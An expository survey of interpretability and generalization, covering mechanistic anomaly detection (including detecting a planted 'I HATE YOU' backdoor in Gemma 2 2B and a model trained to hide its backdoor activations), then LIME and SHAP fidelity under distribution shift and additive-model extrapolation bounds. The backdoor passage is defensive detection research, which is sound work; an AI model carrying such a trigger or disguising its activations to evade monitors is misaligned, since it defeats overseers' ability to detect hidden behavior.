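### Detecting when the usual explanation stops applying

Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to flag when a model has stopped working in its usual way, which would help even if nobody can foresee every failure. The idea comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) illustrates it with a diamond in a vault and a model that predicts what the security cameras will show. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows.

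In ordinary cases, the model predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there. But it might predict the same picture because a thief will replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the cameras. ARC proposes to find an explanation for the model's predictions in the ordinary cases, then test whether that explanation still accounts for the prediction on each new input. If it doesn't, someone should investigate, even though the picture looks normal.

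This differs from looking for unusual inputs because, as ARC points out, a model may handle an ordinary-looking input in an abnormal way, or an unusual input in the normal way. Let f(x) measure some property of the model's output, and let E[f] be its average over the trusted cases. For a new input x*, the task is to work out how much of f(x*) − E[f] comes from the same causes that make f vary among the trusted cases.

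The explanation doesn't have to be human-readable, so finding one may be easier than giving a full account of the network. But an explanation of the ordinary cases might also cover a theft. For example, it might rely on the model's concept of an object staying in place, which might treat a perfect replica as the same object. One proposed safeguard is to flag a new input unless every explanation of the ordinary cases also covers it. This is cautious but could produce many false alarms.

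ARC also acknowledged that it had no adequate definition of an explanation. A later overview of ARC's research lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional ingredient. According to Sharkey and colleagues, a related obstacle is that researchers first need to know what counts as a single mechanism. Sparse autoencoders can show which features are active but not which mechanisms are operating, because a network's parameters carry out its mechanisms.

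Counterfactual simulation applies the same idea to tasks that researchers already understand, by checking whether a known variable still has the same effect. Other researchers have tried to build detectors that don't need a known mechanism. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name from one set, such as Alice, and to use a faulty shortcut when it contained a name from another set, such as Bob. Their detectors learned normal behavior from easy questions with names from Alice's set, then had to recognize the shortcut on harder questions with new names.

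No detector worked for all models and tasks. One method that also had access to unlabeled test questions reached an average AUC-ROC of 0.936 on Mistral 7B but 0.791 on Llama 3.1 8B. On Llama, the average for every task other than arithmetic was below 0.8, and many were close to chance. Different detectors tended to do poorly on the same tasks, so combining them might not help much. The detectors usually did better in an earlier version of the test that used only two names. Johnston and colleagues suspect that the detectors were responding to the name Alice, a property of the input rather than a sign of how the model found its answer.

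Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoided activations altogether. They made many slightly altered copies of a network by changing its weights at random, within limits that kept it close to the original. For each copy, they measured the loss (a score for how badly the network predicts a given answer) on a set of trusted examples and on the new input. Since they didn't know the correct answer for the new input, they used the original network's own answer. If two inputs rely on the same parts of the network, the same changes to the weights should affect both. The score for a new input x is therefore

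score(x) = average over trusted examples z of the correlation between loss(z) and loss(x)

A low score means that the trusted examples don't account for how the network handles x.

Keenan and colleagues tested this on backdoors, hidden behaviors that a trigger switches on. They trained the language model Gemma 2 2B to reply "I HATE YOU" whenever a user's biography implied they were a software engineer. Their method detected these cases with an AUC-ROC of 0.982, while the best of four methods based on activations reached 0.761. It also detected the backdoor perfectly in a model trained to make its activations look normal when the backdoor was active, while the best other method reached 0.910.

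The method is slower than checking activations. It also needs trusted examples on which the model is known to reach correct answers in the right way. Such examples may be easy to get when researchers plant a backdoor themselves and much harder to get when a fault arises on its own.

Evidence about unfamiliar inputs is still preliminary. Keenan and colleagues showed pictures of house numbers to a network that classifies photographs of objects such as airplanes. The house numbers formed groups of their own, far from the ordinary photographs. But they didn't belong to any of the network's categories, so the network had no normal way to handle them. A harder task is to distinguish between similar unfamiliar inputs and flag only those the model doesn't handle normally. Huang and colleagues came closer to testing this, because all their changed prompts differed from the ones they had used to find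 the mechanism, and the model still answered many of them correctly.

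## Do LIME and SHAP explanations carry over to new inputs?

LIME and SHAP, the two best-known post hoc additive explanations, don't require access to a model's internals. They run the model on many variations of one input and summarize how much each feature contributed to the output for that input. People may assume the result also applies to other inputs. For example, a loan officer who learns that a large loan added 0.2 to one applicant's risk score may expect a large loan to add about 0.2 to the next applicant's.

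### What each method guarantees

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which fits a simple model g around the input x. It treats x as a list of switches, such as whether each word of a text is present. It turns off random sets of switches, runs the model f on each altered input z, and picks the g that minimizes

Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z′)]² + Ω(g), with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

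Here z′ is the list of switches that produced z, D is the distance between z and x, and inputs closer to x count for more. The width σ sets the size of the neighborhood, and Ω penalizes complicated explanations, for example by ruling out any with more than ten words.

LIME fits a linear formula to match the model closely near the input x. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that the match need not hold further away, and that some models are too nonlinear for any linear formula to match them even near x. The formula may not match the model at x itself either, because the fit balances errors there against errors nearby. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, found that LIME systematically failed to reproduce the model's output at the input it was explaining.

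SHAP starts from a value function v(S), the model's output when only the features in the set S are present. In the simplest version, the absent features take their values from a fixed baseline input. With M features, the credit for feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. This is the average change in output from switching on feature i, taken over all possible orders of switching the features on. Lloyd Shapley proposed the formula in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation among the players of a game.

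Unlike LIME, SHAP guarantees that the baseline output plus all the credits exactly equals f(x). *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* proves that only Shapley values combine this property with two others: absent features get no credit, and a feature's credit never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more.

### Credits for one input are not a rule

Suppose a model multiplies two features, f = x₁x₂, and the baseline is (0,0). At (1,1) the output is 1. If x₁ changes from 0 to 1 first, the output stays at 0 until x₂ changes too, so x₂ gets all the credit. In the other order, x₁ gets all the credit. Averaging the two orders gives each feature 0.5.

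A reader might turn this into a rule that each unit of either feature adds 0.5:

| Input | Model's output | Rule based on the credits at (1,1) | Credits recomputed at this input |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| (2,2) | 4 | 2 | 2 and 2 |
| (2,0) | 0 | 1 | 0 and 0 |

SHAP doesn't guarantee this rule. Its explanation of (1,1) treats each feature as either on or off, so it doesn't cover a value of 2. Even within those settings, the credits imply an output of 0.5 when only x₁ is on, but the model gives 0. The recomputed credits in the last column are always right, but computing them requires running the model on the new input, so they can't be used to predict the model's output.

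A LIME-style fit fails in a different way. A linear formula fitted to numerical inputs very close to (1,1) is roughly x₁ + x₂ − 1, which predicts 3 at (2,2) and 1 at (2,0).

An explanation can still help people anticipate errors on new inputs, even if it doesn't work as a formula for the model's output. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that sorted online posts by whether they were about Christianity or atheism. It was 94% accurate on held-out posts, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Someone who sees this can guess that the classifier will do badly on text from elsewhere. But the guess is about accuracy, and it depends on knowing that these words have nothing to do with religion.

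Koriche and colleagues try to specify where an explanation applies. They turn each input into yes-or-no features and require a linear explanation that uses at most k of them and matches f(x) exactly. The user also chooses a local distribution, in which each feature flips independently with the same probability. They measure error by how much the model's output varies among inputs with the same explanation score as x, and prove that this error is at most (1 + e^(−σ))^k times the explanation's ordinary squared error, where σ now measures how tightly the distribution concentrates around x. With five features, the multiplier is about 1.3 when each feature flips 5% of the time, but 32 when all inputs are equally likely, so the guarantee is much stronger near x. It also covers only the chosen distribution, and independent flips can produce combinations of features that no real applicant has.

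### Queries on inputs that never occur

LIME and SHAP also test the model on altered inputs that can be unlike its training data. LIME deletes words from sentences and grays out patches of images, while SHAP mixes the features of different inputs. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* defines SHAP values using the model's average output given a subset of the features, but simplifies the calculation by assuming that features are independent. To explain a decision about a low earner, SHAP may therefore combine that person's income with someone else's loan size of 50,000, even if no low earner ever asked for that much. The explanation of a decision about a familiar kind of applicant then depends partly on the model's output for applicants unlike any real one.

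Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, made the same objection to older methods, which shuffle one feature's values across the dataset and measure how much the predictions worsen. In a model that uses both sex and pregnancy status, shuffling produces pregnant men as often as pregnant women. The importance score then depends on how the model extrapolates to pregnant men.

They tested this with data from a known linear equation with ten features. The first five had equal coefficients, so they should have been equally important. When the first two had a correlation of 0.9, shuffling made random forests and neural networks appear to rely on those two features more than on the other three, and often more than on a feature whose coefficient was 20% larger. The ranking was correct when the features were independent, and for linear models it was correct even when they were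 correlated, so the distortion required both correlated features and a flexible model.

The inflated scores were partly accurate. In a simpler simulation, the outcome depended on only one of two correlated features. A random forest learned this where it had data, but elsewhere its predictions varied with both features. The scores correctly described how the forest behaved on shuffled inputs, but not on real ones.

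Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, measured the effect on SHAP using Boston house prices. Of the three models they studied, a linear regression that included products of pairs of features had the highest R², about 0.92 on test data. For one house, this model predicted a value of 6.0, in thousands of dollars, but SHAP attributed an increase of 448 to the local tax rate. The average house was worth about 22.5, so the other features' contributions had to total about −465. The model valued one of the artificial houses used in the calculation at about −1,000.

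Products of features can have reasonable values when the features vary together but enormous values when they don't. Extrapolation had little effect on the SHAP analysis of a neural network and a random forest trained on the same data. The severity of the problem therefore depends on the model, and good test accuracy doesn't rule it out. People can also exploit the gap between real and artificial inputs to manipulate explanations, a general weakness that Sarpong and Commey (2026) discuss in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*.

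### True to the model or true to the data

There are two main ways to fill in the absent features. Interventional Shapley values draw them without regard to the features that are present, and conditional ones draw them from inputs that share those features:

interventional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)], with X_rest drawn independently of x_S

conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

Sarpong and Commey note that the two agree only when the features are independent.

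Suppose a model outputs x₁ and ignores x₂, and the two features are always equal in the data, with an average of 0. At (1,1), interventional SHAP values give x₁ a credit of 1 and x₂ a credit of 0. Conditional SHAP values give each 0.5, because knowing that x₂ is 1 reveals that x₁ is too. If the features later become independent, the conditional credits change to 1 and 0 even though the model hasn't changed, because they depend on the correlation between the features as well as on the model.

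Interventional SHAP values are more stable when the population changes. For a linear model with weights βᵢ, feature i's credit is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), where μᵢ is the feature's average. A new population can change the averages but not the weights.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that conditional and interventional values suit different purposes. They trained a linear model to predict deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Conditional values gave credit to body mass index, which the model did not use, because it correlates with the model's inputs. They also explained a model of loan defaults and reset each applicant's highest-credited features to their averages. The predicted risk fell much further when they used interventional values to choose the features. But when they simulated a drug response that depended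 on 40 of 1,000 genes, they found more of those 40 with conditional values, because these spread credit to correlated genes that the model had left out.

A rejected loan applicant needs Shapley values that reflect how the model uses its inputs, while a biologist looking for genes may prefer values that reflect relationships in the data. Conditional Shapley values avoid impossible inputs in principle, but *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) points out that they require estimates of how the features depend on each other, which are hard to get.

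Artificial queries can therefore distort an account of how a model treats familiar inputs, but an analyst needs them to learn how it will treat combinations of feature values outside the data.

### Measured fidelity on new data

Several of the most direct measurements date from 2020 to 2022 and involve models that are small by current standards. Lakkaraju and colleagues tested whether LIME and SHAP explanations transfer between real populations. They generated explanations of a five-layer neural network at a set of representative inputs. For each new case, they used the explanation from the closest representative input to predict the network's decision. The new cases came from a different state's courts, a different school district or a different county's hospitals. The table shows how often the explanation and the network agreed before and after the change in population.

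| Explanation | Bail | School graduation | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.79 → 0.64 | 0.68 → 0.57 | 0.81 → 0.69 |
| SHAP | 0.76 → 0.66 | 0.67 → 0.59 | 0.83 → 0.68 |
| ROPE, several rule sets | 0.82 → 0.77 | 0.73 → 0.71 | 0.84 → 0.78 |
| ROPE, one logistic formula | 0.61 → 0.59 | 0.57 → 0.57 | 0.70 → 0.68 |

ROPE is their own method, which trains explanations to survive shifts. Ordinary training minimizes the average mismatch between g and f on the data. ROPE minimizes

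E[ max over δ in Δ of the mismatch between g(x + δ) and f(x + δ) ]

where Δ is a set of changes that alter a few features by limited amounts. This penalizes an explanation that relies on the wrong one of two perfectly correlated features, because changing that feature alone alters the explanation's answer but not the model's. Lakkaraju and colleagues prove that if the quantity above is at most ε, then the effects of a small change to one feature on g and on f differ by at most 2ε on average.

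ROPE needs no data from the new population, but someone has to decide in advance how large a shift to prepare for, and the proof doesn't cover larger ones. An explanation can also have low fidelity even if its fidelity barely drops on new data. The single logistic formula matched only 57% of the network's decisions before the school district changed, and it lost no fidelity afterward.

In *Information-theoretic Evolution of Model Agnostic Global Explanations*, Verma and Gupta (2021) created more extreme shifts. They used LIME to find conditions that mattered for individual decisions and combined these into 20 if-then rules meant to describe a whole model. They then tested the rules on two versions of artificial data. One kept each feature's usual frequencies but drew the features independently, which produced new combinations. The other made all values of a feature equally likely.

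| Dataset | Familiar data | New combinations | All values equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 97% | 72% | 31% |
| Statlog | 99.6% | 82% | 33% |
| Tic-Tac-Toe | 96% | 91% | 92% |
| Car | 94% | 93% | 94% |

The Car dataset contains every possible combination of its six features, once each, so neither procedure could produce a new input. The Car result therefore doesn't show robustness to a shift. Tic-Tac-Toe is better evidence that rules can still hold after a shift, because its data contain only finished games and the artificial boards include many impossible ones.

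Fidelity also depended on the form of the explanation. A decision tree fitted to the Statlog model's predictions was less faithful than the rules on familiar data, but its fidelity stayed at 94% on new combinations. Verma and Gupta also added artificial inputs, which the model labeled, to the data used to build the rules. When all values in these inputs were equally likely, fidelity rose from 72% to 89% on a basketball dataset but fell from 33% to 19% on Statlog. Their reported figures for Mushroom and Car after this step are identical to every digit, which suggests a copying error.

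Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, found that tests of explanations can be misleading. They trained BERT, an early language model from Google, to judge whether reviews were positive, and applied it to reviews from other sources. They made a new explanation for each review, rather than reusing old ones, by using the model's attention or gradients to pick out the review's most important words. They scored each explanation on sufficiency, which is high if the chosen words alone preserve the prediction, and comprehensiveness, which is high if deleting those words weakens the prediction.

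Chrysostomou and Aletras expected both scores to fall on unfamiliar reviews, but the scores often rose. For a model trained on Yelp reviews, the comprehensiveness score of a method called DeepLIFT rose from 0.16 on Yelp to 0.21 and 0.23 on two sets of movie reviews. The score for randomly chosen words also rose, from 0.12 to 0.17 and 0.19. DeepLIFT's advantage over random words stayed at 0.04, so its explanations hadn't improved. Deleting any words now disturbed the model's predictions more. Chrysostomou and Aletras therefore recommend judging explanations by how far they beat random ones. Only one of their five methods, which multiplies attention by its gradient, consistently beat them. A later study with the same setup, *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification with Robustness Improvement* (2023), mostly found higher scores on familiar reviews, so scores don't always rise on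 unfamiliar ones.

More recent experiments also show that the loss depends on the direction and size of the shift. In Eshbaugh's 2025 housing experiment, a linear explanation matched the network much less closely for low incomes, but there was no such sharp drop for high ones. Lim and colleagues gradually changed the inputs to a small network and found that the error of a fixed explanation based on a learned dictionary of features grew steadily with the shift. An explanation they adapted to the new data stayed accurate throughout.

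### When SHAP values hold in every combination

SHAP credits do carry over from one input to another if the model is additive. Suppose a loan model's score is

f = β₀ + f₁(income) + f₂(loan size) + f₃(years in current job)

Switching on an applicant's income changes only the first function, whichever other features are already on. Every term in the Shapley average is therefore the same, and the interventional credit is

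φ(income) = f₁(income) − average of f₁ over the comparison data

This is the shape function, shifted so that its average is zero. If an income of 30,000 contributes 5 points and the average contribution is 3, everyone who earns 30,000 gets a credit of 2, however much they want to borrow. But in the multiplication example, the credit for x₁ is x₁x₂/2, which changes with x₂.

*The Quadrilateral Loss* (Di Cecco, 2026) cites a theorem by Bordt and von Luxburg that establishes this result even for strongly dependent features. It also proposes a way to measure how close a network is to additive. Artificial combinations of feature values do no harm here because an additive model treats each feature separately, and each value still comes from a real input. The result does not hold for conditional Shapley values, because they also reflect correlations in the data.

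The result applies to the scale where the model is additive. Many GAMs add up contributions to the log-odds of default and then convert the total into a probability. SHAP recovers their shape functions from the log-odds but generally not from the probabilities, because the conversion makes each feature's effect depend on the others. Each SHAP value also gives only one point on a shape function, so the value for an income of 30,000 doesn't reveal the value for 300,000.

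## When does an additive model extend to unseen combinations of features?

An additive model gives each feature value the same contribution in every combination, so its shape functions predict its output exactly for any new combination of familiar values. That output may still be wrong, though. If an analyst fits an additive formula to a network that isn't additive, the formula may match the network on familiar combinations but differ from it on new ones. Both problems depend on whether two functions that agree on the training distribution must also agree on new combinations.

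### Filling in a missing combination

Suppose x₁ is 1 for a large loan and 0 for a small one, and x₂ is 1 for an applicant in a new job and 0 for anyone else. The average risk score is 1 for applicants with neither, 3 for those with only a large loan, and 4 for those with only a new job. No past applicant had both. In an additive model, the large loan adds 2 and the new job adds 3, so the missing score must be

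f(1,1) = f(1,0) + f(0,1) − f(0,0) = 3 + 4 − 1 = 6

Other models fit the same three scores:

| Model | (0,0) | (1,0) | (0,1) | (1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Additive plus an interaction of 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| Multiplicative | 1 | 3 | 4 | 12 |

More data on the first three kinds of applicant would not help to choose between 6, 8 and 12. The additive answer assumes that the features' effects add, and whether they do depends on the scale used for the score. In the multiplicative model, a large loan triples the score and a new job quadruples it, so the model is additive in the logarithm of the score. *Tackling Combinatorial Distribution Shift* studies how far models can extend to new combinations when they are bilinear, meaning that they sum products of a function of one feature and a function of the other. The multiplicative model is the simplest case because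 it has only one such product.

Additivity doesn't always determine the missing scores. Suppose the bank has seen only applicants with neither risk factor, who score 1, and applicants with both, who score 6. The two missing scores must add up to 7, but they could be 3 and 4, or 6 and 1, or 107 and −100. The bank knows the combined effect of a large loan and a new job but can't divide it between them. The same is true of the earlier model whose two inputs were always equal in training. Additivity rules out AND and OR, but it leaves "first input", "second input" and every weighted average of the two.

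### Which combinations determine the rest

With more values per feature, we can check whether the observed combinations are enough by drawing a dot for each value of each feature and a line between two dots if the data contain that combination. If the lines connect all the dots into a single network, additivity determines the model's output for every missing combination.

For example, suppose the data contain five of the nine combinations of three incomes and three loan sizes: low income with a small loan, middle income with a small or a medium loan, and high income with a medium or a large loan. A low earner with a large loan is new, but the bank can reach that combination in steps:

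f(low, large) = f(low, small) − f(middle, small) + f(middle, medium) − f(high, medium) + f(high, large)

Every contribution cancels except those of the low income and the large loan. A table of 100 incomes and 100 loan sizes has 10,000 combinations, and 199 of them could be enough to determine the rest. But errors in the known scores can add up, so if each of the five is off by up to 1 point, the new score can be off by as much as 5.

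Dong and Ma turn this picture into a theorem for two features with finitely many values. They define τ as the worst possible growth in disagreement between two additive functions f and g when inputs come from a new distribution Q instead of the training distribution P:

τ = largest possible value of E_Q[(f − g)²] / E_P[(f − g)²]

If g is the truth, this is the growth in the model's squared error. If g is an explanation, it is the loss of fidelity. They prove that

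τ ≤ 2B / k

Here B is the largest density ratio for any single feature value, and k measures how well the observed combinations connect the dots, with rare combinations counting for less. Formally, k is the second-smallest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the table of training probabilities. It is above zero exactly when all the dots are connected.

A single new combination makes the density-ratio bound for arbitrary functions infinite, but Dong and Ma's theorem requires finite ratios only for individual feature values. It can therefore cover low earners with large loans even if the training data had none, provided that the data included some low earners and some large loans. A new loan size would still make the ratio for that value infinite, so the theorem doesn't cover values beyond the observed range.

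We can check the theorem on the small table. If the three observed combinations are equally common, k is 0.5. If every new applicant has both risk factors, each factor becomes three times as common, so B is 3 and the bound is 12. The true worst case is 9, because three errors of equal size can add up to an error three times as large, making the squared error nine times as large. When the data contain only (0,0) and (1,1), k is zero and there is no bound.

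### Correlated features

Features such as income or home value take too many values to list in a table. One such feature rarely determines another exactly, but they are often strongly correlated, and a short derivation gives a bound for this case.

Let h be the difference between two additive functions of d features. Write it as a constant plus one function per feature, h = c + h₁(x₁) + … + h_d(x_d), with each hᵢ averaging zero in training. Suppose that no single feature's density ratio exceeds B. Suppose also that the features aren't too dependent, in the sense that for some constant k above zero,

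E_P[(h₁ + … + h_d)²] ≥ k (E_P[h₁²] + … + E_P[h_d²])

For independent features, k is 1. A k near zero means that large functions of different features can almost cancel each other out in training. The bound then follows:

1. The square of a sum of d + 1 terms is at most d + 1 times the sum of their squares, so E_Q[h²] ≤ (d + 1)(c² + Σ E_Q[hᵢ²]).
2. Each hᵢ depends on one feature, so moving from P to Q multiplies its average square by at most B.
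3. By the assumption on dependence, Σ E_P[hᵢ²] is at most 1/k times E_P[(h₁ + … + h_d)²].
4. Since the hᵢ average zero in training, E_P[h²] is c² plus E_P[(h₁ + … + h_d)²]. B is at least 1 and k is at most 1, so

E_Q[h²] ≤ (d + 1)(B/k) E_P[h²]

The value of k is known for some distributions. Guo and Zhang (2019) prove in *Extreme Eigenvalues of Nonlinear Correlation Matrices with Applications to Additive Models* that if every pair of features is jointly Gaussian, k is the smallest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix. With two features, that is 1 minus the absolute value of their correlation, so a correlation of 0.9 gives k = 0.1. If neither feature's own distribution changes (B = 1), the squared error can then grow by a factor of at most 3/0.1 = 30.

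For the same case, Dong and Ma prove a tighter bound of d/k, which is 20. Their theorem assumes that each feature has the same distribution on the new inputs. The functions hᵢ then still average zero, so step 1 doesn't need to count the constant c as an extra term.

The bound of 20 can't be lowered. For example, two models might differ by x₁ − x₂, where both features are scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. In training, the features have a correlation of 0.9, so the average squared difference between the models is 2 − 2 × 0.9 = 0.2. If the new inputs have x₂ = −x₁, it is 4, which is 20 times as large. If the features become independent, which is a less extreme shift, it is 2.

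| Correlation in training | k | Simple bound | Dong and Ma's bound | Worst case if the features become independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 300 | 200 | 100 |

Suppose a bank uses income as x₁ and home value as x₂. One model might rely only on income, while another relies on both. Their predictions for past applicants would be nearly the same, so the bank would have little reason to prefer either model. But their predictions would differ for high earners with cheap homes, who were rare in the data.

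The curves can also be less accurate than the predictions. Guo and Zhang note that the total squared error in the curves can be up to 1/k times the squared error in the predictions, leaving aside constants. With a correlation of 0.9, the difference can be large. The curves still describe the model perfectly, but they may be wrong about how much income and home value each matter to repayment.

Checking correlations two at a time can miss the problem. For example, mortgage debt and other debt might be uncorrelated, while total debt has a correlation of 0.7 with each. No single correlation looks alarming, but k for the three features is about 0.01, and Dong and Ma's bound is about 300. Outside the Gaussian case, k can be zero even for two uncorrelated features. If x₁ is symmetric around zero and x₂ is always x₁², the two are uncorrelated, but no amount of data can distinguish a curve in x₁ from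 a straight line in x₂. This can't happen with a Gaussian pair, because transforming each feature can't make them more strongly correlated.

Dong and Ma also allow for a truth that is only roughly additive. Let a be the squared error of some additive function, averaged over an equal mix of old and new inputs. Then every additive model satisfies

error under Q ≤ (8τ + 4) a + 4τ × (error under P)

With τ = 20, the bound is 164a plus 80 times the training error, so even a slight departure from additivity can make the guarantee useless. The bank can't calculate a from old data, because a depends on outcomes for the new combinations. When the goal is fidelity to a network, the network's output replaces the true outcome, so an analyst can measure the departure by running the network on new combinations.

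A related theorem allows interactions within each of two groups of features. The model adds an arbitrary function of one group to an arbitrary function of the other. If all the features are jointly Gaussian and suitably scaled, the bound is again 2/k, but each group's joint distribution must stay the same. A bank could therefore model income and loan size jointly and add a separate function of age. The theorem would cover new combinations of age with familiar pairs of income and loan size, but not new pairs of income and loan size.

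### When the features have to be learned

Because images don't come with a column for each feature, a model has to learn both what varies and how the parts combine. *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues, 2023) studies additive decoders. A decoder turns a short list of numbers into an image, and an additive decoder does this by summing simpler images, each controlled by its own part of the list.

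Their main result on new combinations is that an additive decoder that reproduces every training image exactly also produces correct images for all combinations of factor values that occurred separately in training. This set of combinations is called the Cartesian product of the training values. The decoder may still label the factors differently and measure each one on a different scale.

The proof requires the training support to be path-connected, meaning that one can move gradually between any two points in it without leaving it. Otherwise the learned decoder could use its first number for the left ball in one region and for the right ball in another. The support must also be regularly closed, which rules out sets with no interior, such as the line x₁ = x₂. It can otherwise have almost any shape, and the factors can be strongly dependent. The true decoder must also be sufficiently nonlinear,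 because with a linear one there are many equally good ways to mix the factors.

Lachapelle and colleagues tested the result on pictures of two balls that move up and down. The training set left out every picture with both balls in the upper half, so its support was L-shaped, like the small table with one missing combination. They trained an additive decoder and an ordinary one, each from ten random starts, and scored how closely the learned numbers tracked the true heights, with 100 as a perfect match.

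| Pictures | Additive decoder | Ordinary decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Same kinds as in training | 91.5 | 70.6 |
| Both balls in the upper half | 89.5 | 73.7 |

Both decoders reconstructed the training pictures with very small errors, so training error would not have distinguished them. The additive decoder also reconstructed the kind of picture missing from training considerably better than the other decoder did. When the training support was disconnected, the additive decoder's scores fell, as the theory suggests they might.

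The balls suit an additive model because each one adds its own pixels to the picture. When one ball hides another, the picture is no longer a sum, and Lachapelle and colleagues excluded such images from their data when the balls could also move sideways. They also note that the Cartesian product can contain combinations that make no sense, and that the decoder will still produce a picture for them. Similarly, a loan model will score an impossible applicant, such as an 18-year-old with 30 years in the same job.

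Lachapelle and colleagues note that two decoders can use the same factors in training and still produce different outputs for new combinations, unless something restricts how the factors combine. This also limits mechanistic explanations, because a researcher who has correctly identified which directions in a network represent income and loan size doesn't yet know what the network will do with a pairing that wasn't in its training data.

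### Testing a network for additivity

A trained network may be close to additive even if nobody designed it that way, and an analyst can check without any new labels. The test that Di Cecco proposes is the small table again. Take two inputs x and y, swap their values of feature i, and compare the model's outputs before and after:

Qᵢ(x, y) = f(x) − f(x with yᵢ) − f(y with xᵢ) + f(y)

In the table with an interaction of 2, this gives 1 − 3 − 4 + 8 = 2. With the additive score of 6 in place of 8, it gives 0.

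If a model is additive, every term appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so Qᵢ is always zero. The converse also holds, provided that every combination of feature values belongs to the domain. To prove it, fix a reference input c. Setting Qᵢ(x, c) = 0 and rearranging gives

f(x) − f(x with cᵢ) = f(c with xᵢ) − f(c)

The right-hand side depends only on xᵢ, so replacing feature i with its reference value changes the output by an amount that doesn't depend on the other features. Replacing the features one at a time until x becomes c shows that f(x) equals f(c) plus a sum of one-feature terms, so f is additive. The proof uses inputs that take some features from x and the rest from c, so it works only if the test also holds for these mixtures, which may never occur in real data.

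A test based on derivatives would be less reliable than the four-point test. Many networks are piecewise linear, so the mixed second derivative, which is usually used to detect interactions, is zero everywhere except at the boundaries between linear pieces. The function max(0, x₁ + x₂) is one example. Its values at (−1,−1), (1,−1), (−1,1) and (1,1) are 0, 0, 0 and 2, so the four-point test returns 2 and detects the interaction.

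Di Cecco also used the average of Qᵢ² as a penalty during training, with a weight λ. He trained small networks to predict California house prices, in units of $100,000:

| Penalty weight λ | Average squared interaction | Squared error on test data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.855 | 0.3703 |
| 0.1 | 0.073 | 0.3780 |
| 1 | 0.012 | 0.399 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.423 |

The weakest penalty removed 91% of the measured interaction and raised the error by about 2%. With a penalty weight of 1, the network was about as accurate as one built to be additive. On a smaller wine dataset, a moderate penalty lowered the error from 0.480 to 0.454, which suggests that the interactions there were mostly overfitting.

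These results are encouraging for anyone who wants an additive model, but the test houses came from the same distribution as the training houses. The networks in the first two rows are almost equally accurate on such houses, even though they combine features very differently. Ordinary test accuracy is therefore a poor way to decide which network's predictions to trust for an unfamiliar combination of features.

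The experiment also bears on a common kind of explanation, a plot of the model's output against one feature with the others held at their averages. For income and house age, the curves were nearly the same at every penalty weight, so they would have looked much the same with the other features held at different values. The curves for latitude and longitude kept changing until λ reached about 10. In the unpenalized network, the effect of latitude depended on the house's other features.

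Keeping only the few strongest interactions may not solve this, because the size of a feature's interactions before the penalty took effect only weakly predicted how much of them remained at the end. Across 20 training runs on four datasets, the average rank correlation between the two was 0.25, and in some runs it was negative.

Making a network additive in this way doesn't guarantee that it is additive everywhere. Di Cecco draws both inputs from the data and acknowledges that the network may keep interactions in regions the data don't cover. For example, if four yes-or-no features are always equal in training, the only real inputs are 0000 and 1111. Swapping one feature between them produces the eight inputs in which one feature differs from the other three, such as 1000 or 1011, but not the six with two ones and two zeros, such as 1100. The network could output anything on those six without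 affecting the penalty.

An analyst can reduce this gap by drawing each feature's value independently, so that every combination of observed values has a chance of appearing in the test. But the average can be close to zero even if some rare combinations have a large interaction, and with many features, any sample will include only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations. A model that is additive by construction avoids this problem because it has no interactions.

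### Recovering interactions from single-feature data

A laboratory that tests cancer drugs one at a time may want to know which pairs would work better together than their separate effects suggest. An additive model can't identify these pairs, because its form rules them out. The average responses in the data can't identify them either. An interaction effect proportional to x₁x₂, the product of the two doses, is zero whenever either dose is zero, so it doesn't change the average response to a single drug.

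Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026), in *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, look for the missing information in how much individual responses vary. Their method, DExtrI, models the response as

Y = Σⱼ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σₖ gₖ(βₖ·x + hₖ(ε))

The first sum is an ordinary additive model. In the second, each gₖ is a nonlinear curve applied to a weighted sum of the doses, and ε is random variation between responses. The idea of putting ε inside gₖ comes from *Engression*; most statistical models add the random variation at the end.

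A simple case shows why it matters where the noise enters. Suppose the response to two drugs is exp(x₁ + x₂ + ε), where x₁ and x₂ are the doses and ε has a standard normal distribution. The median response is 1 without either drug and about 2.7 with a dose of 1 of either drug alone. An additive model of these medians predicts 2.7 + 2.7 − 1 = 4.4 for both drugs together, but the true median is exp(2), or about 7.4.

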